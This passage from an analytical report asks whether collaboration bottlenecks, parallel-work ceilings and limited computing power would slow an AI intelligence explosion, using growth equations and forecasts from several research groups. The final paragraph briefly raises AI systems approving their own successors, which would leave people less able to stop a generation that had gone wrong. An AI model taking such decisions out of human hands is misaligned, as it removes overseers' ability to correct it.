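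Both arguments can be right, since a field of isolated companies may waste a lot of work while the leader still moves faster than it does today. The second argument matters more for a forecast about the first company to automate its research, but how strong that argument is depends on how much the company currently learns from others. A company with a narrow lead probably learns a lot from its rivals, since they will have found things it missed.

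Information still travels between companies as long as people work there. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1 after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison, OpenAI said it later realised that the rumour concerned work by Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI denied having seen their work beforehand. If so, it learned no method from the rumour, but hearing that such problems had become solvable was enough for it to spend millions of dollars on one, and its agents finished within a week.

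The dispute that followed was about credit, which may not matter to copies of an AI but does matter to companies and their employees. It also made people ask whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If scientists decide they can't, that will further limit how ideas reach these tools and get combined with other ideas.

Companies could replace some of the lost contact by publishing more or letting their agents work together, but joint teams would bring new difficulties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents act for different owners and hold private information. An agent from one company would have to decide what it may tell an agent from another, as the British laser physicists did when a competitor visited.

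## Where does collaboration enter models of an intelligence explosion?

Poor coordination would slow automated research, but whether it would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on if the losses stay the same or grow as a company adds agents. Most models of such an explosion use the same short equation, in which a constant loss has a very different effect from a growing one.

### The standard equation

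The economist Charles Jones developed the equation in the 1990s to explain the growth of whole economies. For AI software, it becomes

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of a company's algorithms. If A doubles, the company can get the same performance from half the computing power. Growth is the percentage rate at which A rises, and R is the amount of research effort at any one time.

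The other three symbols describe how research effort turns into progress. Research productivity, θ, scales the speed of progress for a given effort. Parallel returns, λ, determine how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.7, progress becomes only 1.6 times as fast, because some of the extra researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. Rising difficulty, β, determines how much progress slows as A grows, since people usually find the easy improvements first. If β is 1, progress slows to half speed by the time A has doubled, unless research effort rises.

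While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation removes that limit. Suppose a company's stock of chips stays fixed. When its models become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. With λ at 1.4 and β at 1, progress becomes about 32% faster with each doubling of A. With λ at 0.8 and the same β, it becomes about 13% slower, and the feedback loop dies out. Economists often write the condition as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β.

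Research could still speed up a lot even if r were below 1. A company that suddenly gained a million capable AI researchers would probably progress much faster at first, then slow down as improvements became harder to find.

The link between R and A is an assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making models cheaper to run and making them more capable. In its model, efficiency gains work like population growth because they let a company run more AI researchers. Capability gains alone leave the number of researchers fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth. However, companies will probably keep buying chips, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this makes the assumption of fixed computing power conservative.

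Growth economists also disagree about the equation. It belongs to the "semi-endogenous" school, in which a shortage of research talent is the main limit on technological progress. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* contrasts this with a rival school, in which adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up progress. If the rival school's models are right, automating research might accelerate progress much less.

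### Estimating r, λ and β

Researchers can estimate r from history. If progress was steady, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r is the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if algorithm quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would allow an explosion. The 90% credible interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

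Counting only language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think including outside research would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

These knowledge spillovers could also make r misleadingly high for a company that automates its research. Automation would multiply the company's own researchers, but ideas from outside wouldn't arrive any faster. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion when progress depends on software advances elsewhere.

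Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort directly, using OpenAI's spending on computing power and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model algorithms grew about threefold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

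The estimate falls much further if automation multiplies only the labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, all their estimates of r should be divided by three. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6, too low for an explosion. A collaboration problem would have to be very severe to reduce r as much.

It isn't clear that the correction should be so large. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how far labour can substitute for computing power. They fitted two versions of a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output, to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that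 an explosion isn't possible, according to Chan and colleagues.

Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power and algorithms improved together, so historical estimates may attribute to algorithms some gains that needed more chips. The Transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. This misattribution would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

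Separating λ from β is harder than estimating r, because steady growth reveals only their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, that λ means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, used a much lower λ of 0.7 in an earlier model of AI takeoff, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a λ of 0.75.

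Two models with the same r can therefore predict explosions that accelerate at quite different rates. If λ is 0.7 and r stays at about 1.39, β must be about 0.5. Each doubling of A then makes progress about 14% faster, compared with 31% under the averaged estimates.

### A steady loss and a growing one

Collaboration can enter the equation through θ or λ. A problem that wastes the same share of effort at any scale lowers θ, so it changes the speed of progress but not whether progress accelerates. A problem that gets worse as the number of researchers grows lowers λ, which can change both. This classification is this report's own inference from the equation, and the forecasters might classify problems differently.

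Suppose coordination takes 30% of AI researchers' time, as it did in Zarov and colleagues' largest organisations, and that share never changes. Only 0.7 of R is then useful, so with λ at 1.40, progress is 39% slower at every level of A. But each doubling still takes about 76% as long as the one before, as it would without the loss.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that a company only delays the explosion if it moves a constant share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Time lost to coordination has the same effect on the equation, so a 30% loss would make the explosion take about 1.65 times as long.

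A loss that grows as the algorithms improve can prevent the explosion. If the useful share of effort falls in proportion to A^(−γ), λ in effect becomes λ(1 − γ). With the averaged estimates, progress stops accelerating once γ reaches 0.279. At that value, the company would lose 47% of its effort when its algorithms were ten times as good as at the start, and 85% when a thousand times as good.

How a team is organised could determine which kind of loss it suffers. In Zarov and colleagues' formulas, the share of time spent on coordination levels off as a hierarchy grows, so the long-run loss belongs in θ. If every agent talks to every other, the share keeps growing, and halving the time each conversation takes would only let the team grow about twice as large before reaching its limit.

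Most of the evidence on human contact seems to concern θ. An engineer gets less feedback when her teammates are in another building, but that loss has no obvious connection with how many engineers there are in the world. The same is true of the 8% drop in a scientist's publications after a star coauthor dies. Passing on tacit knowledge and training newcomers also take up a share of people's time. Copying could save that time and make every step faster, but it wouldn't make progress accelerate if λ were below β.

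Finding partners and forming ideas together are more likely to affect λ. Ten researchers can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form 499,500, so finding the best pairs gets harder as a company grows. Each additional copy of the same model is also less likely to produce a new idea.

Clusters could work in the opposite direction. If each inventor produces more in a larger cluster, doubling a cluster's size more than doubles its total output. Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676 would add about 0.07 to λ if cluster size causes the higher output, which Wiebe's corrections leave in doubt. Estimates of λ from human history already include any such benefit. Removing it would lower λ from 1.40 to about 1.33, still well above a β of 1.01. Losing clusters would change whether progress accelerates only if λ and β were very close.

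### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

The standard equation holds λ constant regardless of the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one reason to doubt this. A fast-growing population of AI researchers would probably start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving tasks that are harder to divide for researchers added later.

Trammell takes the objection further and argues that anyone can use only so much research effort at once. His example is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone has to build it first.

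He calls anything that helps people or machines divide, coordinate and combine research "parallelization technology". The simulator is one example, and software that manages teams of AI agents is another. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the technology needed to use it. If P is the most effort that a company can use at once, the equation becomes, in simplified form,

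growth of A = θ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

where min(R, P) is the smaller of the two. A company with a million AI researchers and enough parallelization technology for 10,000 progresses no faster than a company with 10,000.

Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier formal version of Trammell's model with a smoother limit. It combines R and A in a function that, in its simplest form, is

(R^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

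Software quality limits effective effort here. If A is 10 and ρ is −1, an R of 10 gives an effective effort of 5. Raising R to 1,000 gives about 9.9, and no further increase in R can bring it to 10. Ho and Whitfill think this avoids the unrealistic prediction that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but they add that the new equation is harder to estimate.

Once AI systems are improving themselves, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases.

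- *An unchanged explosion.* Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort, so the ceiling never gets in the way.
- *A slower explosion.* It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates, but the ceiling holds it back.
- *Ordinary exponential growth.* It improves only fast enough to keep progress going at a steady percentage each year. Automation may raise that percentage, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

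To put rough numbers on these cases, suppose that P rises in proportion to A^φ, and take the averaged values of λ and β. If φ is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the explosion is unchanged. If φ is between about 0.72 and 1, the explosion is slower. At about 0.72, growth is exponential, and below that, growth gradually fades. So each time algorithms become ten times as good, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once must rise more than fivefold for progress to keep accelerating. Trammell doesn't estimate how fast that number would rise.

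Two things keep the ceiling low in AI research, and the more basic is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose the engineer's question about the order of training text takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting two days, and she needs the results of one round to design the next. The project takes ten days whether she has one agent or a thousand. More chips would let her run other projects at the same time, but only faster chips or a method that needed fewer rounds would shorten this one.

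Trammell also argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. A model with ten trillion parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, even if each parameter is a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so big that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Someone or something therefore has to choose which experiments to run, and the results of earlier ones are usually the best guide.

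Coordination is the other limit. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from replacing people with AI systems. This would raise P, but we can't infer from it how P would change afterwards. A company could therefore make very rapid progress in its first year of automated research and then reach the ceiling. Agents that exchanged their internal representations directly, as the essay on automated firms predicts, might coordinate much better, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

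Historical estimates of r can't settle which case applies. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, neither model would predict an explosion. If they improved faster, a forecaster still needs to know how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks the ceiling has generally risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. That would explain why economists could leave the ceiling out of their equation, and why the equation might fail once researchers became abundant. So far, the human workforce has grown by a few per cent a year across the economy, and even OpenAI's staff has only a little more than doubled each year.

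Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the missing quantity. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They could see at what population size additional agents began to duplicate work or create coordination overhead, then improve the agents' tools and see how much that size changed. Comparing populations over the same period would help distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of the problem.

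The agent-team tests in the previous section resemble the first half of this experiment, but they don't show how quickly better models and tools raise the limit, which matters more for an explosion. Using NanoGPT would probably also understate the time spent waiting, because its training runs are far shorter than a leading model's.

The paper behind Trammell's essay suggests using the history of improvements to NanoGPT as another source of evidence. If each improvement works only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, whereas different agents could have found independent improvements at the same time. Studying this history would be cheaper than running thousands of agents, but it would only cover the improvements that people happened to find.

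### Better researchers instead of more researchers

All of this treats AI progress mainly as a way to get more researchers. But a company's AI researchers could also become better at choosing experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

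Research taste is central to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The model combines human programmers and AI agents into total coding labour, and treats research taste separately, as something that makes each experiment more valuable. According to *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research taste with human experts', the model's predicted pace after AI takes over coding depends heavily on how fast taste improves.

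In the model, improvements in research taste alone could cause an intelligence explosion. AI systems with better taste build successors with even better taste, and each doubling of their contribution to research takes less time than the last. Under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, that contribution doubles with about every eight-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability. *TasteVal* estimates 4.6 points instead, which raises the share of simulations with a taste-only explosion from 51% to 88%. The study describes these results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, and they depend on assumptions about the parts of research taste it didn't measure.

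In the standard equation, improving taste would make θ rise with A. If θ is proportional to A^τ, growth becomes proportional to A^(λ+τ−β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, more researchers alone wouldn't cause an explosion, but a τ of 0.3 would be enough to make progress accelerate.

Better taste also avoids much of the coordination problem, because the same number of researchers can achieve more. Trammell accepts this, and lists faster improvement in each AI system's intelligence or research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research. Better taste might not help with experiments that must run in sequence, unless it reduces the number of rounds needed.

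*TasteVal* makes a similar point about another economic model, in which more capable AI helps only by getting more research done with the computing power that runs it. Acceleration in that model requires an elasticity of research effort to capability above 0.154 per point on the index, but reported speedups suggest about 0.09. Choosing experiments better could make up some of the difference by increasing the progress from each unit of computing power spent on them.

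### How the forecasting models treat coordination

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. It compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. That record includes the slowdown from human coordination, so the comparison in effect assumes that automated researchers would face similar diminishing returns to parallel work, even at a far larger scale.

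A later model by Davidson and colleagues adds feedback from the wider economy, because higher output pays for more research (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*). In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The model also includes tasks that are hard to automate, and it still produces an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But these tasks are a bottleneck because they lack automated workers, which is a different problem from having too many workers to coordinate.

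The AI Futures Model recently added the time needed to train a new model before an improved algorithm can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, also adjusts the results by hand for serial bottlenecks that the model might miss. In a quarter of his simulations, he requires at least six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These changes account for delays similar to those Trammell describes, where experiments must run in order, but they don't measure how well agents divide and combine their work.

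Trammell says that parallelization technology is absent from the models economists and AI forecasters have used so far. These models can still represent imperfect coordination, because a λ below 1 allows for duplicated work. But they don't allow the limit on parallel work to become more or less severe as millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people.

### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance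 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI speeds up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts it about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

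The forecasters start from a measured speedup of 1.7 and ask when it will become large enough. They don't say how much of today's research depends on people meeting or exchanging ideas. But the 1.7 comes from a company where people still set priorities and talk to their colleagues, so it includes any help or delay from those contacts.

Extending that speedup to a company without human researchers could therefore be wrong in either direction. Research would go faster than the trend suggests if agents currently spend much of their time waiting for people to agree on what to do next. It could go slower if people are what keeps agents from duplicating work and pursuing the same bad idea. METR's estimate can't distinguish between these possibilities because people were involved in the research throughout.

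The range of METR's estimate also matters. If a company were progressing 1.3 times as fast and 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI would have sped it up by only about 25%. That would be much weaker evidence for automation in 2027 than a 70% gain. Understanding coordination better wouldn't remove this uncertainty about how much AI is helping now.

Other observers have shortened their timelines since METR's assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the essay on fully automated firms, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though it notes that many people remain sceptical of such short timelines. Trammell's model gives sceptics a specific reason to doubt the pace of an explosion after full automation. It gives them much less reason to doubt that full automation could happen in 2027, because the ceiling on parallel work matters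 most once a company has more AI researchers than it can use.

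## How much faster would AI research go without the bottleneck?

No leading AI company has done its research without people talking to each other, so nobody has measured how much faster it would go. But earlier studies show how much researchers lose when contact gets worse, and the calculations below use those losses to work out possible gains. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and several rest on generous assumptions.

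### If contact slows every step equally

Suppose poor contact costs every researcher the same share of their output. In the growth model, this lowers θ, or research productivity. Removing the loss raises θ by

gain = 1/(1 − loss) − 1

A researcher working at 92% of full speed would be about 9% faster without the 8% loss, since 1/0.92 ≈ 1.087.

| Measured effect | Gain from removing it | What the gain assumes |
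|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish 5% to 8% less after a star coauthor dies | 5% to 9% | Every researcher is missing one such coauthor |
| Remote teams produce slightly fewer disruptive papers and patents, after controls | 3% to 5% | Every team works at a distance |
| Inventors patent more in larger clusters, with an elasticity of 0.0676 | 17% for a cluster ten times as large | Cluster size causes the difference |

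The first two gains are probably too high for science as a whole, because other researchers fill the gap when a star scientist dies and most teams don't work remotely. The third comes from 10^0.0676 = 1.17 and depends on an assumption that is still in doubt.

Multiplying the largest figure in each row gives a gain of about 33%, though this counts some of the same contact more than once. Better contact of the kind these studies measured would provide only a small part of the 2-fold to 20-fold speedup that the researchers Forethought interviewed considered possible.

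AI may already have helped scientists more than an extra star coauthor would. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let them do about 21% more of the same work, and they said they put most of the saved time back into research. But people are bad at estimating how much time they save, so the true figure could be quite different.

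### What the gain does in the growth model

Even a modest gain might matter a lot if progress feeds on itself. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the equation from the previous section becomes

growth of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

where A is the quality of the algorithms, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Let θ be 1 per year, λ 0.6 and β 0.4, with A starting at 1. These are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, although their ratio of 1.5 is within the range of historical estimates. The solution is

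A after t years = [1 − θ(λ−β)t]^(−1/(λ−β))

The algorithms are about three times as good after one year and 3,100 times as good after four. The bracket reaches zero after 1/(θ(λ−β)) = 5 years, when growth becomes unbounded. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before then. A thousandfold improvement is a more useful milestone, though also extreme.

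| Change | Years to a thousandfold improvement | Years until growth is unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| θ rises by 9% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| θ rises by 33% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| λ rises to 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| λ falls to 0.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| λ falls to 0.4 | 6.9 | Never |

Removing the largest measured loss from a coauthor's death would therefore bring unbounded growth forward by about five months. Raising λ to 0.7 would bring it forward by 20 months, the same effect as a 50% rise in θ. When λ is 0.4, it equals β, and algorithms improve at a constant rate of about 2.7-fold per year instead of accelerating.

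The delay would also cancel the 9% gain if AI researchers got in each other's way slightly more than expected, so that λ was 0.58 instead of 0.6. A constant loss of effort to coordination could cancel it too. With λ at 0.6, losing 30% of effort, as Zarov and colleagues' largest organisations did, makes progress 19% slower, or 12% slower if θ also rises by 9%. Human teams also spend time on coordination, so part of that 30% would replace effort that research already loses.

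### If people still discuss some of the work

Companies will probably automate most of a research project before they automate all of it. Suppose the engineer's project takes 100 days, including five days of discussion that people still have to do themselves. If agents do the other 95 days of work ten times as fast, that work takes 9.5 days and the project takes 14.5, making it about 6.9 times as fast. Faster agents can shorten the project further, but never below five days, so it can't go more than 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

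The five days of discussion take up a larger share of the project as everything else speeds up. Before automation, removing them would have cut the project from 100 days to 95, making it about 5% faster. Afterwards, removing them cuts it from 14.5 days to 9.5, making it 53% faster. If agents did the rest a hundred times as fast, the project would go more than six times as fast without discussion as with it. In-person contact could therefore have small measured effects today and still be a bottleneck for a mostly automated company.

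Such a company would have good reason to hold fewer meetings. When people do the work, five days of discussion that prevent ten days of wasted work save time. If agents could do the same work in one day, the discussion would take longer than the work it prevented. But an experiment on the wrong question would still use as much computing power as before, so discussion would remain worthwhile before a very expensive training run.

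In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026), an economist at Northwestern University, doubts, based on a similar calculation, that AI will transform research as radically as some people expect. If AI did half of a project's tasks infinitely fast and the other half took as long as ever, the project would go only twice as fast. As he puts it, "Bottlenecks kill infinities". The calculation uses a harmonic mean, an average in which the slowest tasks count most, and he cites his own work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor as evidence that science and invention behave this way.

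Jones's example from economics is statistical software, which takes seconds to fit an equation to a million observations. Doing that by hand would take an economist a lifetime, but economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. Jones admits that the field's progress is hard to measure. The software also doesn't choose the question or build the theory, while automated AI research is supposed to do both. His argument applies to automated AI research only if some essential part of the work stays slow.

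### Small losses in a world full of contact

The strongest objection to these calculations is that no study has removed contact altogether. A scientist who loses a star coauthor still has other collaborators, attends conferences and works in a field that many people built together. Losing one of many contacts might reduce output by 8% even if losing all of them would stop research.

Jones gives an example that fits this objection, though he doesn't apply it to collaboration. A rocket with a thousand parts won't fly if someone leaves out the engine, no matter how good the other parts are. Suppose research is like that, and its speed is the harmonic mean of contact, c, and everything else, e:

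speed = 2/(1/c + 1/e)

Both start at 1. Cutting contact by 10% slows research by only about 5%, but cutting it by 90% slows research by 82%, and with no contact research stops. So a 5% loss found in a study might come from a small cut in something research can't do without.

But the same formula also limits the gain from better contact. If contact became unlimited, research would only double in speed, because everything else would stay at 1. A forecast that AI will remove the bottleneck depends on how much research would gain from more contact, which can be small even if research owes a lot to the contact it already has.

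A weakness of the reply is that the doubling comes from giving contact the same weight as everything else. With a weight of w, unlimited contact would make research 1/(1 − w) times as fast. We can't work out w from the studies of coauthors, because nobody has measured what share of a coauthor's useful contact the star supplied. If it was a fifth, an 8% loss would imply a w of about 0.35, and unlimited contact would make the coauthor about 1.5 times as productive. If it was a tenth, w would be about 0.78 and the coauthor would become 4.6 times as productive. The 9% gain therefore estimates the value of one more star coauthor, and unlimited contact could be worth much more.

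Larger disruptions offer some evidence that discovery can continue with much less in-person contact. The German dismissals, the closure of saloons and the pandemic each cut off far more local contact than one death does, and none of them stopped discovery. But the people involved could still write to each other or meet elsewhere, and in 2020 they could also talk by video, so these cases are only weak evidence about a world without any collaboration.

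The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that AI researchers can do without contact than for the claim that contact holds people back. Under the equal-weight formula, if AI researchers got only half as much from one another as human colleagues do, they would work a third more slowly, other things equal.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimates of how much AI could speed up science. The company classified about 207,000 research sessions and used an economic model to calculate how scientific output would change on a constant budget. Jones is a lead author, so the study isn't independent of his argument about bottlenecks.

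If scientists widely adopted today's AI, output would rise 2.02-fold in statistics, 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In this scenario, AI does 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Simple arithmetic gives similar results. If AI did 52% of the hours without taking any human time, and people spent the time saved on more projects, they could complete 1/0.48 = 2.08 times as many.

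In the most ambitious scenario, AI does all the non-physical work, and output rises 15-fold to 16-fold in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only threefold or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in these laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If they spent all their time on it and worked no faster, output would rise only 2.5-fold. Anthropic's model gives a larger increase, so it must allow more flexibility in how tasks combine or how laboratories spend their money.

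Neither scenario isolates the effect of in-person contact. A company that automated every non-physical task would also automate the conversations those tasks require, so the 15-fold gain already includes any benefit from removing the in-person bottleneck. Adding a further 9% or 33% would count that benefit twice.

According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, and language models produced most of the study's key measures. The study also compares Claude's use only with the time people spend on research itself. Teaching, peer review and other work take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' time, some of which goes to training newcomers, which copies of a trained model wouldn't need.

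The 15-fold figure for computing is probably too high for AI research at a leading company. The model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment, which for an AI company is mainly chips. A statistician can often try a new idea on a laptop, but improving a leading language model may require thousands of processors for weeks.

### Computing power and experiments that must wait

Even people who expect AI to automate AI research disagree about how much limited computing power holds it back. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers did their own work about five times as fast. It interprets an estimate by Anthropic as implying that they would need to work about 40 times as fast, and the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

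The estimates of five and 40 are closer than they look. By the formula used in the engineer's project, progress doubles if 38% of research stays at its old speed and the rest becomes five times faster, or if 49% stays at its old speed and the rest becomes 40 times faster. None of these estimates relies on that formula, but it shows that other limits could easily be much larger than the 5% of time spent on discussion.

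Agents should help most with small experiments. Forethought's interviewees thought that most of the cost of a small experiment was the time spent writing code, and said that researchers fix most bugs at small scale before attempting larger runs. An agent that writes code quickly therefore makes small experiments much cheaper but helps less with large ones, where the chips cost far more than the programmer. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's available computing power rose during the period when its researchers ran a record number of experiments each, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in experiments came from agents.

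AI research may also need more computing power as it advances. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant computing power to develop, the amount used doubled each year. If it doubled because the remaining improvements are harder to find, a company that fitted ten years of progress into one would need about 1,000 times as much computing power for such an improvement by the end of that year. But researchers may simply have used more because they had more chips, in which case the requirement wouldn't rise so steeply.

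More chips also can't shorten the engineer's five two-day rounds of experiments, because each round has to wait for the last. If her 100-day project includes those ten days and five days of discussion, agents can speed up only the other 85. If they do that work ten times faster, the project takes 23.5 days. Removing the discussion would cut that to 18.5 days, and removing the wait for experiments instead would cut it to 13.5.

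### Testing results and deciding what to do

Scientists already seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. About 41% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI helps it think of 20 and test 12, the backlog grows by eight a month, but the number of results rises by only 20%. The laboratory could still gain more than 20% if it got better at choosing which 12 to test. That would require research taste, and the surveyed scientists also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

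Checking the AI's work takes time too. Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise an answer. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. In AI research, a program can check many results, so checking should slow it less than it slows biology. Checking would still take time for results that no program can score, such as whether a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested.

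People may also want to keep making some decisions themselves. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its figures for agents' work because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Its staff still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Some of these decisions depend on people outside the company. Anthropic's chief executive has called for coordination on the pace of AI development, and Anthropic expects its figures on automated research to change if such coordination happens.

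A company may have good reason to take its time deciding whether each new model is safe enough to help build the next one. If each decision takes two weeks, the company can go through at most 26 generations a year, even if its agents do everything else instantly. Letting AI systems decide could be faster, but people would then have less chance to stop a generation that had gone wrong.
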